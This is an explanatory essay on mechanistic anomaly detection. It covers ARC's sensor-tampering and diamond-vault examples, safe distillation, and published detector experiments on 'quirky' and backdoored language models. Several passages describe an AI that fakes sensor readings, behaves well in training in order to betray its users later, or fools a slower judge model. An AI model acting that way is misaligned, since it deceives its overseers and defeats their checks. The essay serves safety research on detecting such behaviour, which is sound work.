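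Suppose we explain these passes by two mechanisms, being prime and being a Carmichael number. Carmichael numbers account for 7 of the 1,236 passes, or about 0.6%. With ε at 1%, the anomaly test would flag 561.

But a single explanation also covers all 1,236 passes. A number n greater than 1 passes for every a exactly when no prime divides it twice and, for every prime p that divides it, p − 1 divides n − 1. If n is prime, the only such p is n itself, so both conditions hold. They also hold for 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. This explanation is correct, short and more general than the first, and if it is the reference, 561 passes. However, it covers primes and composites like 561 alike, and someone looking for primes needs to distinguish them.

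ARC could reply that this condition doesn't explain why so many numbers pass. Explaining that requires the fact that every prime meets the condition automatically, whereas a Carmichael number meets it through a series of coincidences. A sub-explanation could then leave out the coincidences. This reply seems right for the Fermat test, but it relies on a precise account of what it takes to explain a frequency, which is part of what ARC is still looking for.

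ARC hoped to show that an efficient algorithm can always distinguish two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. It had no counterexample, and better primality tests do distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. But it gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It also warned that nobody could say precisely what "distinct mechanisms" means, so people might redraw the categories to avoid an awkward example. Someone choosing a reference explanation could similarly pick one that avoids an awkward case.

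### What a verdict says about knowledge

A program that runs only the Fermat test treats 561 like any prime. If the reference has separate mechanisms for primes and Carmichael numbers, the anomaly test rightly flags this case, but it would be odd to conclude that the program knows 561 isn't prime, because nothing in its calculation represents being prime.

ARC draws the same comparison with a predictor that can't tell happy people from faked sensor readings. In some sense such a predictor doesn't know which it is predicting and couldn't answer honestly even if it tried. ARC still wants to prevent the resulting disaster, and warns against using a concept as vague as knowledge to excuse it.

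Christiano's reply to Kumar gave a condition under which a model doesn't know that anything odd is happening. The model may still not know when that condition fails, so a flag doesn't mean that the model knows.

The test can also flag an input when the fact holds and the predictor represents it correctly. ARC considers how to check whether an AI system's plan would put a real strawberry on a plate. The shape, colour and flavour normally occur together because real strawberries have these properties, which they inherit from other strawberries. Someone could instead sequence a strawberry's genome, synthesise an identical one, grow the plant and pick a berry. ARC concludes that this berry would not count as a strawberry, because its genes occur together through copying rather than ordinary descent.

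Most people would call an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry a strawberry. A predictor might well have a part that stands for strawberries and correctly indicates that one is on the plate, but the test would still flag the plan. ARC first thought this was a bug, then decided it was exactly right. It compares the case to asking an AI system to take you somewhere. You wouldn't want the system to kill you and put a perfect copy at the destination. That is a good reason to care about an object's history, but it also shows that "there is a strawberry on the plate" and "there appears to be a strawberry on the plate for the usual reason" are different claims.

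### One explanation for safe and unsafe cases

Kumar worried about the opposite error, in which an input passes although the diamond is gone. He compared two explanations of why the trusted footage looks safe. One is about the world: the diamond is in the vault, the cameras work and the predictor predicts well. The other is about the circuits in the network that produce a steady image.

The part of the network's explanation that researchers call object permanence might be just a group of circuits that behaves like object permanence on the trusted inputs. On a new input, the circuits could work as before and the footage could look normal even though the diamond was gone. The explanation of the network would then apply to both safe and unsafe cases, while the explanation about the world would apply only to the safe ones.

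Christiano replied that the explanation about the world isn't a heuristic argument. A heuristic argument can't just be a claim that the predictor works. It has to explain which activations are correlated and why this leads to good predictions. He also said that one explanation may cover both the training behaviour and the new input, as long as another covers only the training behaviour. He asked for a concrete example that specified what had happened in the vault and which circuit would treat it like an undisturbed diamond. He didn't think one could exist, but he was very interested in seeing any attempt.

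Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, suggested a model whose deceptive reasoning already affects its outputs in training, so any explanation of those outputs includes that reasoning. Christiano replied that such a model always decides to tell the truth in training, so a sub-explanation can replace this decision with the constant "tell the truth" and explain the training behaviour just as well. When the model later decides to lie, the sub-explanation no longer explains its output, and the test flags the input.

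This answer works if the decision is a separate part of the explanation that one can hold constant. With the merged reference for the vault, one can't separate tampering from the guards in this way. The condition that covers both primes and Carmichael numbers also has the structure that Kumar's objection requires. But a fact about numbers doesn't show that a trained network could have that structure, and nobody in the exchange produced a network that does.

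### The latest common cause of two sensors

Xu told Filan that he wants the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be in the vault "for any reason". Filan imagined the devil demanding to play chess for the diamond. An AI system that won would have protected the diamond in an entirely new way, and the test should allow this.

ARC's proposal with the camera and the pressure plate aims to find the latest common cause of the two readings, meaning the last point that their causes share. For an ordinary diamond, that point is the diamond being in place. With only the camera, nothing would distinguish this point from the others in the causal chain from the guards to the image.

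A simplified model shows how this could work. Let V be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, and let H be 1 if someone hacks both sensors and 0 otherwise. Assume that V and H are independent and that their effects add up:

camera = V + H

plate = V + H

Cov(camera, plate) = Var(V) + Var(H)

Variance (Var) measures how much one quantity varies, and covariance (Cov) measures how much two vary together. If the diamond is there half the time, Var(V) is 0.25. If hacking occurs once in 10,000 cases, Var(H) is about 0.0001, or 0.04% of the covariance. A sub-explanation that must account for 99.9% of the covariance can therefore leave out Var(H) but not Var(V), so the test flags a hack and passes a real diamond.

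This solves the problem with the 200 guards. Suppose guard 37 stops a robber. Any sub-explanation has to account for why the camera shows the diamond, so it has to include the arrest, which kept the diamond in the vault. It also has to include the diamond's effect on the agreement between the sensors. The footage therefore passes, however finely the reference divides the events that kept the diamond safe. The game of chess passes for the same reason.

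However, the proposal requires the reference to treat the diamond's being in the vault as a single part. Suppose the reference has separate variables for "safe because guard 37 made an arrest" and "safe because nobody came at nine o'clock", each linked directly to both sensors. With enough such variables, a sub-explanation could leave out any one of them, and the false alarms would return. If the reference merges V and H into "something makes both sensors look right", hacking goes undetected. The choice of division still matters, but only at one point in the chain of causes, which is an improvement over having to divide the whole history correctly.

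The result also depends on which sensors people chose. According to Xu, a system whose standard is based on five cameras would ignore a sixth until people collected trusted inputs that included it. Filan worried that almost anything useful an AI system did might alter the sensors, such as making electronics more reliable or keeping the people who watch the footage healthy and alert. Xu suggested making such changes slowly, so that people can check that everyone is still safe and then retrain the system with the new sensors. If people upgraded all the cameras at once, they might lose the ability to check.

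### Harmless novelties and half-finished tampering

David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who wrote *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, doubts that any boundary can separate tampering from harmless surprises. He imagines a robber who sends nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI system builds its own nanobots, which shoot down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that, if the trusted inputs included no nanobots, a test could conclude that the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason and still flag tampering.

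He suspected that much smaller changes, such as a robber using a slightly different type of drill, would also cause false alarms. His colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. But he wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful while the test was so poorly defined.

A broader definition of the usual reason would avoid these alarms, but it might also cover betrayal. Suppose an AI system behaves well in training only because this will help it gain power later. Matolcsi argues that when it turns on its users, it does so for the same reason. Filan made a similar objection to Xu. Someone learning chess uses familiar reasoning only in a very general sense, and in that sense, an AI system that has always been waiting for a chance to betray its users also uses familiar reasoning when it does so. Xu called the objection "extremely valid". Part of his answer was to ignore how the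 system came up with its plan and test only why the plan leads to good footage.

ARC's later proposal uses the fact that half-finished tampering is easy to spot. If someone fakes the image on one camera but not on another, the two images contradict each other. An honest defence that is only half carried out may let the robber get away with the diamond, but the cameras will all show that it is gone. One could therefore use the predictor to work out what the sensors would show if the AI system carried out only some of its planned actions, and reject the plan if any subset of them led to contradictory readings. This test would not reject an honest plan for being novel.

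Matolcsi calls the idea clever but sees several problems. A plan with 50 actions has 2⁵⁰ selections, or about 10¹⁵, though he expects an efficient search could deal with this. A plan that hires people to tamper with the cameras is harder to handle. They tamper with every camera if the plan includes the hiring and with none if it doesn't, so the readings agree either way.

The test could also reject an honest plan. If the robber is trying to tamper with the cameras and the AI system defends them all, carrying out only half of the defence would leave half of the cameras showing a false image. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

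One might deal with the hired helpers by deleting parts of the explanation instead of actions. An explanation of why the plan works would include their tampering with each camera as a separate part. But an explanation of an honest defence would also include the fact that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi has no idea whether deleting this would make the predicted readings contradict each other. The verdict again depends on which parts the explanation has.

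### Using a slower model as the standard

One can remove explanations from the definition of an anomaly by comparing the network with a model that people already trust. ARC calls this variant safe distillation. The trusted model is reliable but slow, perhaps because it reasons at length before answering. Researchers train a faster and smarter model to give the same answers, and worry that it will behave well only during training. An anomaly is then a disagreement:

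anomaly(x) ⇔ fast(x) ≠ slow(x)

This definition doesn't use a reference explanation, a division into mechanisms or an ε. If both models output whether the diamond is in the vault, it doesn't matter how new the robber's drill is. Matolcsi describes the case with yes-or-no answers because two models could easily output different, equally good chess moves.

This variant requires someone to already have a trustworthy procedure for answering the question. ARC says that it needs a formal specification of what people want to elicit. In the diamond example, that means a procedure, however slow, for working out whether the diamond is there, even after a robbery that would fool any person watching. The original problem arose because people had no such procedure. The slow model used as the standard can also be wrong, and if it misses a theft that the fast model detects, the definition counts the correct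 answer as an anomaly.

In a related version, the slow model judges the fast model's output instead of working out its own answer. The Alignment Research Center points out that a smarter model might fool such a judge into approving a catastrophic output.

Running the slow model on every input would also take too long, defeating the purpose of having a fast one. Spot checks would help only with frequent failures, but a single theft is enough to lose the diamond. If researchers ran the slow model on a random 1% of inputs, they would have about a 95% chance of noticing at least one of 300 disagreements, but only a 1% chance of noticing a disagreement that occurred once.

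ARC therefore wants to detect disagreements in about the time that the fast model takes to run. According to Matolcsi, the rough idea was to find parts of the two models that play the same role, and use them to predict the slow model's answer from the fast model's internals. He is very pessimistic about this. His example is a strong chess program and the minimax algorithm, which chooses a move by working through every possible continuation. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead (five by each player) means considering about 590 trillion sequences. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine matching the program's activations to parts of that search.

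Researchers may still need to explain why the two models usually agree. A disagreement would still be well defined, since anyone with enough time could run the slow model and check. But the method for detecting disagreements quickly could give different results depending on which explanation it used. The definition also doesn't establish what the fast model knows, because when the models disagree, the fast one may be hiding the theft or may have failed to notice it.

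## Testing the choice of reference on trained language models

In the vault example, changing the reference explanation could reverse the verdict on an arrest or on tampering, but the vault is fictional. To find out whether the choice matters as much in a trained network, researchers would have to use several full explanations of that network as references and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest published work compares simpler anomaly detectors on language models trained to answer questions in two different ways.

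### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and trained eight open models on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. For example, Bob puts a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. When he checks an addition, he accepts the result only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36.

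Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer. For example, Tokyo is both north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so Bob's answer is correct, but the reason for it is different. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect this kind of difference.

The models' activations still encoded the correct answer when the models gave Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations, on Alice's prompts only. For Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so these prompts can't show which of the two a probe is predicting. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer, but some in later layers predicted Bob's answer instead. Two interpretations of the network that fit Alice's prompts equally well therefore gave different answers on Bob's, and which interpretation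 the researchers got depended partly on the layer.

They also built an anomaly detector from the probes' outputs. It learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The detector's average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

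But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by checking for that name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for Alice's role and 16 for Bob's. The trusted prompts combined four of Alice's names with the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used the hardest quarter and names that had not been used to train the detectors.

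An older benchmark, which Redwood Research released in 2023, is about measurement tampering. According to Johnston and colleagues, it pairs generated stories with measurements that may be wrong, and the trusted cases are those where the measurements match the facts.

### Different descriptions of the same trusted inputs

Johnston and colleagues trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors on them. Each detector combines a set of features with a scoring rule. The simplest features are the model's activations. Attribution features concern attention heads, the components that move information between words. They estimate how much replacing each head's activations with their average would change the final answer. Probe-shift features estimate how much these replacements would worsen a probe's predictions of the answer.

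The scoring rules compare a new input's features with the trusted ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features x are from the trusted average μ, allowing for how much they normally vary:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted features. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around the new input with the density around its nearest trusted neighbours.

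These two rules can disagree completely. Suppose the only feature is a number close to −1 on half of the trusted inputs and close to 1 on the other half. If the feature is 0 on a new input, the Mahalanobis distance is about 0, the lowest possible, because the average is about 0. But no trusted input is near 0, so the local outlier factor is high. Both rules describe the trusted inputs accurately, and the inputs don't determine which rule to use.

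Like a reference explanation, a detector summarises normal behaviour, and researchers flag whatever doesn't fit. The table gives AUROCs for two detectors that both use the local outlier factor, one with activations and one with attribution features. For each model, both detectors use the same trusted prompts and scoring rule.

| Questions | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
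|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the city's population above a given size? | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Is a review positive or negative? | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
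| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |

On sentence pairs, detectors using Mistral's activations did hardly better than guessing, while those using attribution were nearly perfect. On reviews, activations worked better than attribution in Mistral but worse in Llama. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Among detectors that judge one input at a time, the best average was 0.852 for Mistral, with probe-shift features, and 0.762 for Llama, with activations. Giving a detector all the unlabelled test prompts at once raised the best averages to 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama.

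The detectors responded to more than wrong answers. Detection using activations and the local outlier factor averaged 0.841 for Mistral on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.807 where they disagree.

AUROCs also put limits on how much two detectors disagree. An AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one normal and one abnormal input, that a detector puts in the right order. Let A₁ and A₂ be the AUROCs of two detectors on the same inputs, and D the share of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Ignoring tied scores, if A₁ + A₂ is at least 1,

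|A₁ − A₂| ≤ D ≤ 2 − A₁ − A₂

For Mistral's sentence pairs, D is between 44% and 53%, so the choice of features changes the order of about half the pairs. For the hemisphere questions, the two AUROCs are almost equal, but D could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

The same caution applies to the correlations that Johnston and colleagues report. Across tasks and layers, AUROCs for activations with the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for activations with the local outlier factor, but at only 0.60 with those for attribution. The correlations show only that detectors based on activations do well and badly on the same tasks, and these detectors might still flag different prompts. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most of them draw the same distinctions, which may be right, but the correlations don't establish it.

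### Attempts to find a better description

The research group EleutherAI had tried to improve on plain activations by using attribution, but its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no attribution method did so consistently.

In EleutherAI's detailed results for Mistral, the scoring rule matters a lot. On the hemisphere questions, activations scored 0.988 with the Mahalanobis distance but 0.846 with the local outlier factor. Attribution features scored higher with the local outlier factor, at 0.853 compared with 0.666 for the Mahalanobis distance. The 2025 paper gives 0.814 instead of 0.666, so some of these gaps may be unstable.

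Adding more to the description didn't reliably help either. On the sentence pairs, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.908 with attribution features and 0.568 with activations. Joining the two sets of features into one list lowered the score to 0.468, though the joined list scored 0.997 on the hemisphere questions. Averaging the two detectors' anomaly scores instead gave 0.909 on the sentence pairs but only 0.851 on the hemisphere questions. Two other ideas also failed. A probe trained to recognise common misconceptions averaged 0.642, and checking whether rephrasing a question changed the model's answer averaged 0.506.

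One experiment came closer to explaining the model by swapping activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts. The researchers found a single connection, between the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 and 31, that seems to play a large role in switching between the two behaviours on several tasks. The method needs known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector. But attribution features that cover only attention heads omit this connection, just as an explanation can omit an important mechanism.

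EleutherAI had held out Llama as a second model for checking its methods. The group's *MAD research update 2* reports that every detector performed poorly on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks. Two other ways of representing the activations performed about as well as, or worse than, the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, which expresses activations as a few active features from a learned dictionary. The group then made the work a lower priority.

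In 2026, Keenan and colleagues tested their method on a quirky addition model. The method makes small changes to a network's weights and compares how the losses change. It separated Alice's prompts from Bob's perfectly, but addition was already among the easiest tasks for other detectors, and this version used the original two names and had no shift from easy to hard questions.

Their backdoor experiments are more informative about the choice of description. They trained a language model to give a hostile reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. Four detectors based on activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761 on this model, while their own detector scored 0.982. All five had access to the same trusted data.

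Even small choices within their method mattered. An image can be scored by averaging its correlations with all the trusted images, or by averaging within each class and taking the highest result. For one attack on a classifier of traffic signs, the first option had a defence rating of 0.996 and the second 0.704, where 0.5 means the defence achieves nothing. For the same type of attack on a classifier of everyday objects and animals, the second option was slightly better, at 0.983 against 0.957.

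### Other reasons for a low score

A detector can also fail because there is nothing to detect. Llama learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob on the population questions and the reviews, but not on the sentence pairs, the science questions or the hemisphere questions. Most detectors did poorly even where it had learned to. EleutherAI found that detection depended strongly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, and those averages were closer together in Llama.

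The trusted prompts may also be unrepresentative. On the science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and more than 99% were "false" in the test set. Almost any description of the trusted prompts would make normal test prompts look strange.

More importantly, these detectors don't contain explanations in the full sense. A Mahalanobis distance has no mechanisms to leave out, so there are no sub-explanations to compare with an ε. Also, no one established that the descriptions were equally good before comparing their results. Activations may be a poor description of how Mistral judges sentence pairs, in which case a proper standard for explanations would have excluded that description from the start. The results therefore support only the conclusion that trusted inputs alone don't determine what counts as an anomaly, and that reasonable ways of summarising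 them can give very different results.

### A direct test

In a LessWrong post on experimental work in this field, Erik Jenner and his collaborators also warn that some explanations of the trusted data may be unsuitable for detecting anomalies.

The hand-built XOR network shows how this can happen. Add a third input, c, which is always off in the trusted cases:

p = a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c, q = b ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬c, m = a ∧ b

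r = p ∨ q ∨ m ∨ c, s = m ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q

output = r ∧ ¬s

With c off, this is the original network, so account 1, which names r and s, and account 2, which names p and q, both still have perfect scores. Let an account capture a case if the neurons it names and the output all have the values that it predicts from a and b. When c is on, the verdicts are:

| a | b | Output | Account 1 as reference | Account 2 as reference |
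|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | flagged | flagged |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | passes | flagged |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | passes | flagged |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | passes | passes |

In the two middle rows, the output is correct, but c produced it. This goes undetected under Account 1 because r has the expected value, though for an unexpected reason. A stricter test would switch a and b off and check whether r also went off. In these rows, that test would flag the case under both accounts. The method of checking capture therefore has to be specified along with the reference.

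This network was built to produce a disagreement, so it can't show how often trained networks do. An experiment could find out as follows:

1. Train a small network on one quirky task with varied names, and confirm that it learned both Alice's and Bob's behaviour. Keep it small enough to list every explanation of a chosen type, as researchers have done for XOR.
2. Using only trusted Alice prompts, collect all the explanations that score within a tolerance set in advance. Check their scores on further trusted prompts, and merge explanations that translate into one another.
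3. For each remaining explanation, fix its division into parts, the value of ε and the test for capture before looking at any Bob prompts.
4. Use each explanation as the reference for the same n new prompts, including harder ones for both Alice and Bob.
5. Count the prompts that at least one reference flags and at least one passes.

If R is the set of references, the main result is

disputed share = (1/n) × |{ x : ∃r, r′ ∈ R with F_r(x) ∧ ¬F_r′(x) }|

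This share can only grow as R grows, so the researchers should also report the average disagreement between pairs of references. They should separate Alice's prompts, where a flag is a false alarm, from Bob's, where a pass is a miss. Comparing overall flag rates wouldn't be enough, because two references that each flag 5% of the prompts could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 10% of the prompts.

The experiment also needs comparisons that isolate the cause of any disagreement. Running the same reference twice with different random replacements of activations would measure the noise. Rewriting an explanation in another notation should cause no disagreement beyond that noise. Dividing one explanation into parts in several ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from the division and how much from differences between the explanations.

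If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produced no disputes, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar prompts would produce one, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Jenner and his collaborators consider causal abstraction a practical basis for detectors in a larger model, but nobody could list all the explanations of such a model. A single dispute beyond the noise would still show that the choice of reference matters for that model, but finding none might only mean that the search missed an explanation that disagreed.
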